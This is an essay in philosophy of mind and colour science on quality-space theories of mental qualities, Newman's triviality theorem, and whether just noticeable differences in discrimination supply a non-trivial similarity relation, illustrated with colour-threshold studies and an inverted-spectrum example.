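# Discrimination capacity as the basis of similarity in quality spaces, and the triviality objection

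## Mental qualities, quality spaces and the triviality objection

A mental quality is the property of a perceptual state that enables the perceiver to pick out a perceptible property, such as the red of a London bus. People loosely call both the bus and the perception of it red, but the mental quality belongs to the perception, and the bus stays red when nobody sees it. Sounds, smells, tastes, pressures and pains have mental qualities too. According to quality-space theory, what makes a mental quality the one it is is how similar it is to each of the others. The main objection to the theory rests on a theorem from 1928, according to which any collection with enough members already has whatever pattern one specifies.

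A quality space is an ordering of mental qualities, or of the stimuli they distinguish, by similarity and difference. Colour is the standard example. In Clark's *A Theory of Sentience* (2000), distance in the ordering stands for dissimilarity, so two reds lie close together and a red and a turquoise lie far apart. Lights and patches under laboratory conditions need only three dimensions: hue, saturation (how vivid the colour is) and brightness. Orange lies between red and yellow. Clark thinks a definition of orange can contain only facts of this sort, so it would be something like "a reddish yellow, as similar to red as to yellow, and more similar to either than to turquoise". Red, yellow and turquoise need definitions of the same kind, so the whole set has to be defined at once.

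The order is not an order of wavelengths. A wavelength of 600 nanometres lies between 580 and 620, but Clark denies that this is why orange lies between yellow and red. Physically different mixtures of light, called metamers, can look exactly the same orange, and it makes no clear sense to say that all of these mixtures lie between all those that look red and all those that look yellow.

Defining mental qualities by their relations to one another promises an objective description of them, which many philosophers have thought impossible. Thomas Nagel argued in 1974 that an objective account of conscious experience must leave out its subjective character, and Ned Block holds that words can at best point to an experience that the hearer must have for herself. Rosenthal (2025), in *Objective foundations for the study of mental qualities*, replies that the task looks hopeless only if one tries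 to describe the qualities one at a time. For example, a person who is told which familiar shades an unfamiliar shade lies between knows a good deal about it.

Relations among hues also stay the same across people even when the stimuli for those hues differ. Clark describes people with normal colour vision looking through an array of greenish chips for the one that is neither yellowish nor bluish. Each person reliably picks the same chip each time, but different people pick different chips. The chip Otto picks may look bluish to Sally, and hers may look yellowish to him. No single chip can therefore define that green for everybody. But Otto and Sally each have some green that is neither yellowish nor bluish, and it has the same place relative to their other hues.

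Five American philosophers did most to shape the idea of quality spaces. Wilfrid Sellars proposed that sense impressions have counterpart properties, such as red\* and green\*, which resemble and differ from one another as the colours of objects do. W. V. Quine suggested a behavioural test of similarity, in which one stimulus is more like a second than a third if a response conditioned to the first carries over to the second but not the third. Carey (1994), in *Does learning a language require the child to reconceptualize the world?*, also counts Quine among those who think that early representations of the world draw on a perceptual quality space. Nelson Goodman studied how to derive an order from matching alone. For example, if x matches y and y matches z, but x does not match z, then y belongs between them. Austen Clark developed the idea into a detailed theory of the senses, in which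 qualitative character is entirely relational. David Rosenthal moved the basis of quality spaces from people's judgments about their own experience to tests of which stimuli they can tell apart.

Rosenthal also distinguishes having a mental quality from being conscious of it, which many philosophers treat as the same thing. Rosenthal (2023), in *Qualities and Consciousness*, points out that people can discriminate stimuli they report not seeing, and argues that mental qualities enable this discrimination just as they do in conscious perception. He explains what makes a state conscious separately, with his higher-order thought theory, on which a state is conscious when its owner has a thought that she is in that state.

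On this view, a person's awareness of a mental quality can even misrepresent it. In an experiment by John Grimes, a conspicuous item in the middle of a display changed from green to red during a rapid eye movement, and 18 per cent of viewers missed the change. Rosenthal thinks that these viewers had a red quality while it still seemed to them that they saw green. One could object that things did come to seem red to them and they failed to notice the change, but Rosenthal reports that in a replication, viewers who missed the change often remained aware of the earlier item. Block and others who hold that mental qualities are conscious by nature reject this separation of qualities from awareness. Anyone who accepts it has to allow that a system could have mental qualities without being conscious of anything.

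### Newman's theorem

In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), Bertrand Russell held that people know only the structure of the physical world beyond their perceptions. They can know that things in that world stand in some relation with a certain pattern, but not what the relation is. The mathematician Max Newman replied in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928) that this amounts to knowing almost nothing.

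Newman begins by defining when two systems, each a set of objects with a relation among them, have the same structure. They do if their members can be paired one to one so that two members of the first stand in its relation exactly when their partners stand in the relation of the second. His example is a group of people, some of whom know each other, and a sheet of paper with a dot for each person and a line between the dots of any two who are acquainted. The two systems have the same structure even though people are not much like dots and acquaintance is not much like a line.

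His theorem is that for any collection of things, and any structure compatible with the number of things in it, some system of relations among those things has that structure.

An example with four objects, a spoon, a brick, a train ticket and the Moon, shows why. The target structure is a row of four colours, red, orange, yellow and green, in which each colour neighbours the next. The objects can be paired with the colours in any way, for example the Moon with red, the spoon with orange, the ticket with yellow and the brick with green. A relation N can then be defined by listing the only pairs it holds between, which are the Moon and the spoon, the spoon and the ticket, and the ticket and the brick. N holds between two objects exactly when their colours are neighbours, so by Newman's definition the four objects, under N, have the same structure as the row of colours.

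The proof used only the fact that there are four objects. Any of the 24 ways of matching them with the colours would have worked, and these give 12 different rows if one ignores which end comes first. The target does not have to be a row either. In Newman's example, one object bears the relation to each of the other three, and no other pair stands in it. The same method works for bigger structures. One matches the members of the structure with the objects one to one, copies the related pairs across, and treats the resulting list as a relation. The list qualifies because, in the logic Russell used, a relation is just the set of pairs (or triples, and so on) that it holds between.

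Most people will want to object that N is not a real relation. Newman calls such relations "fictitious", but he argues that excluding them helps little, because merely trivial relations can serve the same purpose.

Claims about structure can still be informative despite the theorem, but Newman's point is that they must concern the structure set up by a specific relation. "These four people form a chain of acquaintance" is informative because acquaintance is a specific relation and the four might all have been strangers. "There is some relation under which these four people form a chain" would be true of any four things, including a spoon, a brick, a ticket and the Moon.

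### A bicycle lock with the structure of colour space

If the claim that a system's states have the structure of colour space requires only that some relation among the states has this structure, it means only that the system has enough states. For example, a bicycle lock with three dials of ten digits has 1,000 settings. We can divide colour space into 1,000 cells, with ten steps each of hue, saturation and brightness, assign one setting to each cell, and call two settings similar to the degree that their cells are close. The settings then have the structure of colour space at this resolution, with an orange between a red and a yellow. Shuffling the assignment makes no difference, and any system with more than 1,000 states would also work, since we can leave out the extra ones.

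Serious research can have the same problem. In *The Newman Problem of Consciousness Science*, Kleiner examines what researchers commonly require before they call a mathematical space the structure of someone's experience. Its points must be qualities of the experience, and the relations among the points must exist. In a colour space with distances, the relation is a set of triples, each containing two colour qualities and a number for how similar they are. But a set of triples exists whenever its members do, so requiring the relation to exist adds nothing. Kleiner believes that a better definition of structure dissolves the problem.

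Kleiner thinks the problem is worst for animals and machines. With another person, one can point to an orange and a red and explain that the similarity in question is between how the two look. Animals lack a suitable language, and Kleiner says that large language models do not use language the way people do. In both cases a researcher can only describe the structure abstractly, and Newman's theorem applies in full to such descriptions. His main example is integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness with an algorithm that turns a description of any system into an elaborate mathematical structure, which is supposed to specify what the system experiences. Kleiner argues that, on the usual reading, the structural part of the theory's claim specifies nothing beyond the number of elements.

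The philosopher David Chalmers (2012) reaches the same problem in a different way in *Phenomenal Structuralism*. He considers describing each colour experience by three numbers between −1 and 1, which give its position on red–green, yellow–blue and brightness axes. If any function from experiences to numbers counts as an axis, then any set of experiences no larger than the set of real numbers, such as a collection of smells, will have axes that map it into the colour cube. Chalmers concludes that there must be constraints on what counts as an axis, and suggests that an axis might have to correspond to a natural or fundamental aspect of experience.

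Clark's version of quality-space theory is less exposed to the triviality objection than the bare structural claim, because he specifies that the relation placing orange between red and yellow is qualitative similarity. That would be a definite relation in Newman's sense, provided something settles which relation it is. Rosenthal argues that introspection is too unreliable to settle this for human beings, noting that people are slower and less accurate when they match how colours look to them than when they match the colours of the objects themselves. Introspection is also no help with a system that cannot report on its states, such as a bicycle lock. Given Newman's theorem, the quality-space theorist therefore has to say what makes one relation among a system's states, out of the enormous number that exist, the similarity relation.

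### The discrimination answer

Rosenthal offers a candidate relation, though he developed it mainly to avoid relying on introspection. Two stimuli are one just noticeable difference (JND) apart if a perceiver can tell them apart but could not if they were physically any closer. Testing outward from one stimulus, JND by JND, could in principle chart the whole space. Rosenthal holds that the similarity between two mental qualities is a function of how many JNDs lie between the stimuli they enable the perceiver to discriminate. Listing pairs cannot create such a relation, because it depends on which stimuli the perceiver can tell apart, including those she would tell apart if someone presented them. This suggests a requirement that can be called causal anchoring, on which a relation counts as real only if it is reflected in how the system responds to stimuli. The relation N between the Moon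 and the spoon is not reflected in anything that either of them does. The lock opens for one combination and stays shut for the other 999, so its responses sort combinations into at most two classes, whatever pattern one draws over its settings.

How far this answer applies depends on the case, and systems that discriminate stimuli differ in several ways. The five questions below are this reference's own way of comparing cases, and Rosenthal is not committed to them.

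1. Does the system respond differently to different stimuli? The response need not be a verbal report. Rosenthal accepts any indication that the stimuli are distinct, including forced guesses and priming (the effect of one stimulus on the response to a later one), and he notes that experimenters can train animals to respond in ways that reveal their JNDs. If the answer is no, there is nothing to anchor a similarity relation to.

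2. Would it do so for stimuli never presented? Any record of tests is finite, and someone could have written the same responses down in advance. If the discriminations would also hold for stimuli that nobody has presented, they have counterfactual support. Rosenthal needs this, since he concedes that nobody would in practice construct a quality space one JND at a time. His definition of a JND already includes a claim about what would happen if the two stimuli were closer.

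3. Do the discriminations fix a graded order? Knowing that orange differs from red and that green differs from red does not tell anyone which of them is nearer to red. The philosopher Holger Lyre has objected to Rosenthal on these grounds that JNDs yield only "pairwise discriminations". Rosenthal's distances come from counting JNDs, and the count depends on the perceiver's having limits. A system that could tell any two stimuli apart, however close, would have no JNDs to count.

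4. Do the inner states in question produce the discriminations? This is the condition of mediation: the states that supposedly stand in the similarity relation must be the ones that do the discriminating. Clark gives a reason to expect structure in such states. If a creature's discriminations vary in three independent ways, then the states between its sense organs and its muscles must vary in at least three ways too, just as a switch with four wires cannot connect six people. The argument covers only states on the route from stimulus to response. Other states in the same system might line up beautifully with the colours and have no effect on anything it does.

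5. Does the system itself use the differences? A mental quality enables its *owner* to pick something out, and it is not obvious that everything with differential responses is an owner in that sense. A device may register a difference that matters only to the person who reads the dial. This question has less to do with triviality than with whether discrimination is enough for having qualities, and it asks for more than Rosenthal's account plainly requires. He himself remarks that people making perceptual decisions function somewhat like measuring devices.

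## Human colour vision: a quality space built from discriminations

Human colour vision is the best-studied case for testing whether discriminations can supply a similarity relation. Vision scientists have measured colour thresholds for more than eighty years. Their subjects can also report which colours look alike, so researchers can compare a space built from thresholds with subjects' judgements of larger differences.

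### From thresholds to a space

Rosenthal starts with an experimenter showing one person a colour sample and another that is physically very similar, and looking for any indication that she can tell them apart. Near the threshold her responses will vary from trial to trial, so two samples count as discriminable if she indicates a difference on some fixed percentage of trials, sometimes 50 per cent and sometimes more.

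The experimenter then works outward, varying the sample in every physical way that produces a new JND and repeating the procedure from each new sample. The resulting chart may need more than two dimensions because colours can vary in several ways. Eventually a further change produces a stimulus that the person cannot see, which marks the edge of the space.

The distance between two colours in the finished chart is the number of just noticeable differences (JNDs) between them. If 20 JNDs separate an orange from a certain red and 60 separate it from a certain green, the orange is more similar to the red. Rosenthal answers Lyre's complaint about pairwise discriminations by saying that a colour's subjective appearance consists in its seeming to someone that she perceives a certain type of stimulus, so the order among stimuli carries over to appearances. He does not appeal to counting JNDs here,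 but his reply assumes that the stimuli already have an order, and only the counting provides one.

The steps need not be physically equal. In the nineteenth century Ernst Weber and Gustav Fechner proposed laws relating the physical size of a JND to the strength of the stimulus. Rosenthal concedes that one might well argue that JNDs in their sense do not exist, but his own definition involves no such law.

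So far the chart contains only stimuli. Rosenthal gets from there to mental qualities with the premise that a person can discriminate two stimuli only if they elicit different mental qualities in her. Every discriminable difference among the stimuli then corresponds to a difference among her qualities, so the chart of stimuli is also a chart of qualities. Rosenthal had defended this step in several earlier papers, including one from 2010. In 2015 he used JNDs to explain what makes sight and hearing different senses. People can tell colours from sounds however they vary physically, so no colour is one JND from any sound, and a chain of JNDs that starts with a colour never reaches a sound.

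Lee (2021), in *Modeling Mental Qualities*, describes the step from discriminations to qualities as standard practice but denies that the space of discriminations exactly matches the space of qualities. Someone may see an object as crimson when she looks straight at it, but as no particular shade of red when it is in the corner of her eye. If every point in the space stands for a precise shade, no point stands for this less precise quality. Lee therefore represents qualities by regions, with larger regions for less precise ones. Rosenthal adopts this proposal.

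Rosenthal also thinks that his method avoids a kind of holism. Clark has to define all the colours together, whereas Rosenthal defines a mental quality as the property that enables someone to discriminate a particular stimulus from its barely discriminable neighbours. An experimenter can identify those neighbours physically, without first identifying any qualities, so Rosenthal can define one quality without defining the rest.

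Others who build on the same idea disagree about this. Berger, in *Quality-Space Functionalism about Color*, calls such views "quasi-holistic". He identifies each colour by its location relative to all the others in the space of discriminations, and thinks a creature cannot see any colour unless it can see enough others. Something like Berger's reading seems hard to avoid when we compare two people. Otto and Sally pick different chips as the green that is neither yellowish nor bluish, so "the quality that separates this chip from its neighbours" describes a different green in each of them. To find which of Sally's qualities corresponds to Otto's, we have to look at where each green lies among that person's other hues.

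### The dispute over similarity ratings

Asking people how similar colours look would be much quicker. In multidimensional scaling, an experimenter collects judgements about groups of three samples, such as "this one is more like that one than like the other", and a computer looks for an arrangement of all the samples whose distances fit the judgements. Rosenthal does not object to this as a shortcut, but he thinks it cannot tell us what similarity between mental qualities is.

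His main reason is that an experimenter controls which stimulus a person sees but not which mental quality it elicits. She can present the same stimulus repeatedly, but she cannot assume that it elicits the same quality each time. If people rate their own experiences, it is therefore unclear what they are rating. The only independent check on which qualities they have is what they can discriminate, so one would have to rely on discrimination anyway.

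A space built from discriminations also includes colour differences that a space based on how colours seem to people would leave out. Rosenthal cites experiments reported by Diana Raffman in which people judged slightly different colours to be identical, although their performance on matching tasks reflected the difference.

Judgements about the relative similarity of three samples raise a further problem. Rosenthal agrees that orange is plainly more similar to red than to green. But he thinks that without an account of what relative similarity is, it is unclear even how to think about questions such as whether red is more similar to turquoise than to forest green. Animals without language also cannot be asked such questions.

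Clark had hoped to avoid relying on verbal judgement by using Quine's test of whether a conditioned response carries over from one stimulus to another. Rosenthal objects that, as Quine himself admitted, the test yields "a very disconnected relation", leaving many stimuli unranked. He adds that the results will almost certainly depend on which response the experimenter trains. A lever press might carry over from orange to red only, while a fear response might carry over to green as well, and the test provides no way to tell which response reveals the real similarity. Clark also mentions the rates at which subjects confuse one stimulus with another, but Rosenthal doubts that these would be robust enough.

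One could instead settle the judgements about triples by counting JNDs. Clark rejects this because the distances between stimuli one JND apart vary. Rosenthal replies that any other measure of relative similarity would vary more.

Many researchers instead start from subjective similarity and try to explain it. Fleming and Shea (2024), in *Quality space computations for consciousness*, begin with the claim that people experience red as more like orange than like green or blue, and ask how theories of consciousness could account for this. Rosenthal's arguments are good reasons not to *define* similarity by ratings, but if a space built from JNDs disagreed systematically with people's judgements, the disagreement would still need explaining.

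### What measured thresholds look like

David MacAdam published the classic measurements of colour discrimination in 1942. An observer repeatedly adjusted a mixture of coloured lights to match a reference colour, approaching it along lines of different orientations. Around each of 25 reference colours, MacAdam drew an ellipse showing how widely the matches scattered in each direction. The ellipses vary greatly in size and tilt across the colour chart. The data come from one observer at one fixed luminance (a physical measure of brightness). *A Metric for Three-Dimensional Color Discrimination Derived from V1 Population Fisher Information* (2026) reuses them to test a model of colour discrimination.

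MacAdam's ellipses show the standard deviation of colour matches, not discrimination thresholds. Hong, Bouhassira and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive characterization of human color discrimination thresholds*, treat the two as comparable by assuming that a threshold is proportional to the noise that makes matches vary. MacAdam needed some 25,000 adjustments for his 25 colours. Measuring thresholds throughout colour space is harder, because even at fixed luminance the reference and comparison colours can each vary in two dimensions, so an experimenter has to cover a four-dimensional range of pairs.

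Hong and colleagues managed this for one plane of equal luminance with eight people aged 22 to 30. On each trial, three blob-shaped objects appeared on a screen for one second. Two had the same colour, and the person had to pick the odd one out. The researchers set the threshold at two-thirds correct, compared with one-third for guessing. An algorithm chose the colours for about 6,000 trials per person. The first 900 covered the plane roughly evenly, and the rest concentrated on pairs that would reveal the most about thresholds.

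The researchers then fitted a model to the answers. In the model, each colour produces a noisy internal response, and the amount and direction of the noise change smoothly from one colour to the next. The fitted model gives a probability of success for any pair of colours in the plane, including pairs that no one saw.

To check the model, the researchers mixed in another 6,000 trials per person that they did not use to fit it. With these they measured one threshold in the conventional way for each of 25 reference colours, using 240 trials per colour. The conventional thresholds correlated with the model's at 0.84 on average, ranging from 0.73 to 0.96 across the eight people. For seven of the eight, the two sets of thresholds also agreed in overall size. The model slightly overestimated the lowest thresholds and underestimated the highest.

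Thresholds were smallest for colours near the grey of the background and grew with distance from it. The ellipses around the reference colours were mostly elongated, and their long axes tended to point towards the grey. These patterns held for all eight people, who differed most for colours far from grey.

This is the closest anyone has come to carrying out Rosenthal's construction, at least for one slice of colour space. Hong and colleagues assumed that thresholds change smoothly, so they did not work outward one JND at a time. For most participants the experiment took only twelve sessions of about an hour and a half, and half of the trials were for checking the model. Preliminary work suggests that the method will also work for all three dimensions.

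People discriminate best near the colour to which their eyes have adapted, and Hong and colleagues stress that the size and shape of thresholds depend on adaptation, the task, and the spatial and temporal properties of the stimuli. With a pink background instead of a grey one, the number of JNDs between two colours would presumably have been different. Rosenthal accepts that a person's ability to discriminate varies over time, and concludes that their repertoire of mental qualities varies slightly with it. On his view, then, someone who has been staring at a red wall may for a while have a somewhat different set of colour qualities, at somewhat different distances from one another, which is surprising but not absurd.

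### Matching is not transitive

Suppose ten numbered chips run in order from orange towards red, and a person can tell two chips apart only if their numbers differ by at least two. She can tell chip 4 from chip 6, so by Rosenthal's premise they give her different mental qualities. Chip 5 therefore cannot give her the same quality as both, even though she cannot tell it apart from either.

Rosenthal knows that matching can fail to be transitive. He also notes Goodman's proof that one sample can be one JND from another without the second being one JND from the first. He compares both to the irregularities that turn up in any very fine measurement, for which there are standard adjustments.

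This seems too quick as a reply about transitivity. The ten-chip example involves no measurement error, since the person responds perfectly consistently. Transitivity fails for any perceiver with a limited ability to discriminate when the steps in a series of stimuli are finer than that limit. A better reply is available elsewhere in the same paper, where Rosenthal allows a stimulus to belong to two sets of indiscriminable stimuli at once. Chip 5 would belong to one set with chip 4 and another with chip 6. He represents such sets by tiny overlapping regions and accepts that the corresponding mental qualities overlap too. This blocks the contradiction, because chips 4 and 5 no longer have to share exactly one quality, but it leaves unclear which quality chip 5 elicits on a given occasion.

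Goodman's own repair, which is neater, counts two samples as having the same quality only if they match exactly the same samples. Chip 4 matches chips 3, 4 and 5, and chip 5 matches chips 4, 5 and 6, so they have different qualities, even though nobody could discover this by comparing the two directly. The difference shows up with chip 3, which matches chip 4 but not chip 5. Sameness of quality is now transitive, because two samples that each match exactly the same samples as a third must match the same samples as each other. Berger similarly treats each location in the space as the class of all stimuli with the same discriminability profile.

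The drawback of this repair is that it gives the person ten qualities, because each of the ten chips matches a different set of chips, although only four JNDs of two chips each fit into the row. Finer chips would give still more qualities, and if colour varies continuously there may be no limit. Goodman's criterion therefore implies a great many differences in quality that the person could detect only by way of a third sample, whereas Rosenthal gives separate locations only to stimuli that are a JND apart. However, the criterion fits better with Rosenthal's claim that individuation is local, since the chips that distinguish 4 from 5 are all close to them and turquoise has no role.

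### Large differences are less than the sum of small ones

Rosenthal's rule for distance has a precedent in colour science. In the nineteenth century, Hermann von Helmholtz proposed that the difference between two widely separated colours is the sum of the small differences along the shortest path, or geodesic, between them. Hong and colleagues call this the geodesic hypothesis and consider it an open question. Rosenthal seems committed to some version of it, since he maintains that there is "no measure of similarity or difference other than number of JNDs".

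Any such measure is additive. If colour B lies on the shortest path from A to C, the distance from A to C is the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C. When distance is counted in JNDs, 10 steps from A to B and 10 from B to C make 20 from A to C.

In 2022 Roxana Bujack and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory reported that people perceive a large difference in colour as less than the sum of the small differences in between, an effect colour scientists call diminishing returns. Brainard's commentary, *Proximity matters*, describes the experiment. People judged which of two comparison greys was more similar to a reference grey. Some of the comparison greys were close to the reference and others far from it. The researchers then fitted two models to the judgements. One placed the greys along a line, with whatever spacing best fitted the data, and required distances to add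 up. The other also allowed a further function to transform the distances before they determined the judgement. The model with the extra function did substantially better on held-back data, and the function flattened out as distances grew.

The result bears on Rosenthal even though the researchers did not measure anybody's JNDs. The additive model could use any spacing of the greys along the line, including the one that a count of JNDs would give, and it still fit the judgements less well than the non-additive model. If the greys do lie on a shortest path, no additive measure, including a count of JNDs, fits these judgements as well.

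Brainard has two reservations. Bujack and colleagues assumed that the shortest path between two greys runs through other greys, which is plausible, but they did not establish it. They also collected their data online and pooled them across people, and it is unclear whether pooled judgements could fail to be additive even if each person's judgements were additive.

Stark, Turton and Bujack, in *Diminishing Returns in Perceptual Color Space*, repeated the test on two lines of colours, one from green to pink and one from blue to orange. They kept lightness constant and chose lines that are close to shortest paths according to several independent measures. Each of 755 people recruited online saw 60 sets of three colours and indicated which outer colour was more different from the middle one. The models that allowed for diminishing returns predicted the choices better on both lines. Stark and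 colleagues still pooled the answers, so Brainard's worry about individuals remains.

They also found that the strength of the effect varies across colour space. The function fitted to the green–pink line matched the blue–orange choices less well than a function fitted to the blue–orange line, and vice versa.

This last finding is the more serious one for Rosenthal. If the flattening function varies across colour space, two pairs of colours that are each 30 JNDs apart may differ in how similar people judge them to be, and a count of JNDs leaves that out. If the function were the same everywhere, he could include it in his account, since he writes that similarity between qualities is "a function of" how many JNDs separate the stimuli. A pair 60 JNDs apart would still be less similar than a pair 30 JNDs apart, but by a smaller margin.

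He could reply that these are just the sort of subjective similarity judgements that he considers unreliable. I doubt this is enough.

The participants compared colours on a screen and did not have to introspect. Their judgements departed from additivity in the same direction on all three lines, which unreliability alone would not explain. He could also insist that similarity between mental qualities is simply the number of JNDs between them, and that people's judgements reflect only how the qualities appear to them, which on his theory can differ from the qualities themselves. But he claims that spaces built from discriminations fix those subjective appearances too, and a systematic mismatch at large distances counts against that claim.

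Diminishing returns may still leave much of the space intact. Stark and colleagues cite evidence that the shortest paths are the same whether they are calculated from small differences alone or with diminishing returns taken into account. *The Geometry of Color in the Light of a Non-Riemannian Space* (Bujack, Stark and colleagues, 2025) defines hue, saturation and lightness using only a measure of perceived difference that allows for diminishing returns. So a chart of JNDs may correctly place orange between red and yellow but misrepresent how much further away turquoise is.

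### Telling colours apart by their edge

The discussion so far assumes Rosenthal's premise that someone who can tell two stimuli apart has a different mental quality for each. Papineau (2015), in *Can We Really See a Million Colours?*, rejects the corresponding claim about conscious colour experience. People can detect differences among well over a million coloured surfaces when comparing them side by side. Most philosophers infer that people are capable of over a million different conscious responses to colours, but Papineau thinks they may have only a hundred or so, a number he uses purely for illustration.

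He proposes that colour vision involves two kinds of state. One classifies a single surface, for example as orange or navy blue. The other arises when two surfaces are next to each other and registers how they differ, for example that the left one is redder and less bright. A person can therefore see immediately that two adjacent surfaces differ, even if each produces the same response individually.

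Papineau concludes that, in a series of orange shades numbered so that each is just noticeably different from the next, orange 23 beside orange 24 can look exactly like orange 27 beside orange 28. On his account, the person sees the same thing in both cases, which is two oranges with the same slight difference between them. On the usual view, the two pairs must look different because all four shades look different from one another.

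Papineau's main evidence is that most people can reliably judge only a few dozen colours to be the same or different when the colours are shown one after the other. Defenders of the usual view attribute this limit to memory. Papineau replies that people may never have had the finer information, although he allows that memory could account for some of the shortfall.

The philosopher Joshua Gert raises a related objection to inferring a matching space of qualities from discriminable stimuli, emphasising the role of edges and other visual discontinuities. People are much better at detecting changes in relative luminance than in absolute luminance, and there is evidence that the visual system has a limited range of responses, which it reassigns to fit the current range of stimuli. On this view, the results for the ten chips need no correction. Chips 4 and 5 differ too little to produce a visible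 edge, as do 5 and 6, but 4 and 6 differ enough to produce one. These facts about edges do not show which chips share a quality.

If Papineau and Gert are right, the JNDs among the stimuli and the order they give are still real. But on their view that order does not transfer to mental qualities, because the state that registers a difference belongs to the pair of stimuli, and there need not be a distinct state for each colour.

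Rosenthal does not discuss either objection in his 2025 paper, but he agrees there that subjective appearances are coarser than discriminations, and he allows mental qualities to differ in ways the person is not conscious of. He could therefore accept Papineau's hundred conscious responses and still hold that there are a million qualities. This does not answer Gert, whose objection covers unconscious qualities too. Rosenthal also claims that people sense spatial boundaries only through differences in properties such as colour, which would mean that seeing an edge requires a different colour quality on each side. But the objectors deny this, and he gives no separate argument for it that would persuade them.

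In the study by Hong and colleagues, the three objects stood apart from one another, each in its own small virtual room, and people still discriminated finely. This is evidence against the simplest version of the objection, on which people merely detect a line where two colours meet. It does not refute Papineau, because participants could see all the objects at once and look back and forth, so a state that compares the colours could still explain their discriminations. The model's success is not evidence either way, because the model assigns a separate internal response to each colour from the start, and the researchers say that they are not committed to any particular account of how the limits on discrimination arise.

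Koenderink, van Doorn and colleagues (2026), in *An empirical three-dimensional metric field for color space*, separated their colours with a thick black outline to remove edge cues. Eight observers adjusted a central disc until it looked notably different in quality from the ring around it, starting from 35 reference colours spread through the range a standard screen can display. From the results, the researchers estimate that this range contains 1,000 to 2,000 notably different regions.

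That is far closer to Papineau's number than to a million, but it is weak support for him. The observers decided for themselves what counted as a notable difference, rather than marking the smallest difference they could detect, and the typical diameter of their regions varied by a factor of about four between observers. Koenderink and colleagues see no conflict with the larger estimates. They take each region to span roughly ten threshold steps in each of three dimensions, so a thousand regions would contain about a million discriminable colours.

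The comparison between simultaneous and successive presentation is harder for Rosenthal to accommodate. His definition of a JND does not specify whether the two stimuli appear together or one after the other. A person can discriminate over a million colours when they appear together, but perhaps only a few dozen when they appear in turn. Rosenthal expects discriminative ability to vary with circumstances, but he describes the resulting variation in people's qualities as slight, and this difference is large. To choose simultaneous presentation, he would need to show that people do poorly on successive colours because their memory fails. Papineau thinks that the number of different responses people have to single colours depends on how the brain is organised, and that neither threshold data nor introspection can easily reveal it. If so, even a complete record of which colours a person can tell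 apart would not settle whether she has a separate inner state for each one.

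## A shuffled colour circle: which arbitrary relations discrimination rules out

Suppose that someone sees eight hues of equal brightness and vividness, which lie on a circle in the order red, orange, yellow, lime, green, turquoise, blue, purple and back to red. For simplicity, suppose also that neighbouring hues are ten JNDs apart, so the circle is 80 JNDs long. If we ignore shortcuts through greyer colours, the distance between two hues is the number of JNDs along the shorter arc, so red is 10 from orange, 20 from yellow and 40 from green, which lies opposite it.

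We can define a second distance by shuffling the hues into the order red, green, orange, turquoise, yellow, blue, lime, purple and counting ten for each step between two hues in this new order. The two distances are the same for some pairs of hues and very different for others.

| Pair | Distance in JNDs | Shuffled distance |
|---|---|---|
| red and purple | 10 | 10 |
| red and orange | 10 | 20 |
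| red and green | 40 | 10 |
| yellow and blue | 40 | 10 |
| orange and lime | 20 | 40 |

By Newman's definition, the two circles have the same structure. If we pair red with red, orange with green, yellow with orange and so on down the two lists, the JND distance between any two hues equals the shuffled distance between their partners. Any purely structural description of one circle, such as that each hue has two others at distance 10 and one at distance 40, is also true of the other. The eight hues have 40,320 possible orders. Each circle corresponds to 16 of them, because starting at a different hue or going round the other way doesn't change the distances, so there are 2,520 different circles. They all have the same structure, so structure alone gives no reason to prefer any of them.

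The person's discriminations do give a reason to reject the shuffled distance. If that distance were the number of JNDs, an experimenter starting at red would reach green after ten steps. Ten steps lead to orange in one direction and purple in the other. Green is forty steps away in either direction, and the route through orange also passes through yellow, lime and dozens of intermediate shades that the person can tell apart. The shuffled distance still exists as a list of pairs and numbers, as Newman's theorem guarantees, but it is not what Rosenthal means by similarity.

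Discrimination can rule out shuffled circles only with the help of the intermediate shades. The eight hues form 28 pairs, and the person can tell the members of every pair apart, so tests on these hues alone give the answer "different" 28 times, which fits all 2,520 circles equally well. Lyre (2022) objected in *Neurophenomenal structuralism* that JNDs provide only pairwise discriminations, and he was right about tests like these.

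But suppose the experimenter uses 160 samples, each half a JND from the next. Each sample then matches the two beside it and no others. A rearrangement that preserves every match has to keep each sample beside the same two neighbours, so it can only rotate the circle or flip it over. Only 320 rearrangements do this, out of a total number with more than 280 digits. Matching is not transitive, which made it hard to say how many qualities a person has, but here this helps because it fixes each sample's place between its two neighbours.

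### Swapping inner states along with their causes

Some rearrangements don't change any discriminations. Suppose Ann and Bea can tell exactly the same samples apart, but red light produces in Bea the state that green light produces in Ann, and green light produces in Bea the state that red light produces in Ann. Bea's orange and lime states are also swapped, as are her purple and turquoise states, while yellow and blue light affect both women alike. The effects of each state are swapped along with its causes, so Bea calls tomatoes red and stops at red traffic lights.

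Bea's swap is a version of the inverted spectrum puzzle. On the evenly spaced circle, it is a reflection with yellow and blue on the axis, and it preserves all 28 distances, so no test of what the two women can tell apart would reveal it.

Rosenthal replies that an inversion can stay hidden only if the space has an axis of symmetry. For example, if red is moved three JNDs towards purple, it is 7 from purple and 13 from orange, and its distances from the other seven hues are 7, 13, 17, 23, 27, 33 and 37. No other hue has neighbours at 7 and 13, so a rearrangement that preserves all the distances must leave red where it is. It must also leave every other hue in place, since no two are equally far from red.

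Bea's swap now shows up in her behaviour. Green and turquoise light give her the qualities that Ann gets from red and purple light, which are 7 JNDs apart. If Bea's qualities keep their distances from one another, she will find 7 JNDs between green and turquoise, where Ann finds 10.

Human colour space is very probably asymmetrical. MacAdam's uneven ellipses suggest this, and the most vivid yellows are light while the most vivid blues are dark. But thresholds also vary from person to person, so a discrepancy of three JNDs between Ann and Bea could be ordinary variation. Detecting an inversion would require an asymmetry larger than this variation, or a pattern of discrepancies across the whole space.

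Rosenthal also argues that if a space were symmetric, with identical relations on both sides of the axis, it would represent the qualities on the two sides as identical. One side would be redundant, and the space would "fold over on itself". There would then be no second set of qualities for Bea to have swapped with the first.

This argument proves too much. On the evenly spaced circle, folding along the yellow–blue axis would make red and green the same quality. But Ann can tell red from green, so by Rosenthal's own premise they elicit different qualities in her. Rotating the circle can also carry any hue to any other, so if having the same pattern of relations were enough for being the same quality, Ann would have only one hue quality, even though she can tell 80 hues apart.

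He would do better to rely on his local definition, which identifies a quality by what it enables someone to discriminate. On that view, red and green are different qualities even in a symmetric space, because they enable Ann to discriminate different stimuli. It also implies that Bea has the red quality when she looks at a tomato, whatever state realises it. Comparing people whose responses to stimuli differ slightly, such as Otto and Sally, is harder, because the comparison has to use places in the space, and these are unambiguous only if the space is asymmetric.

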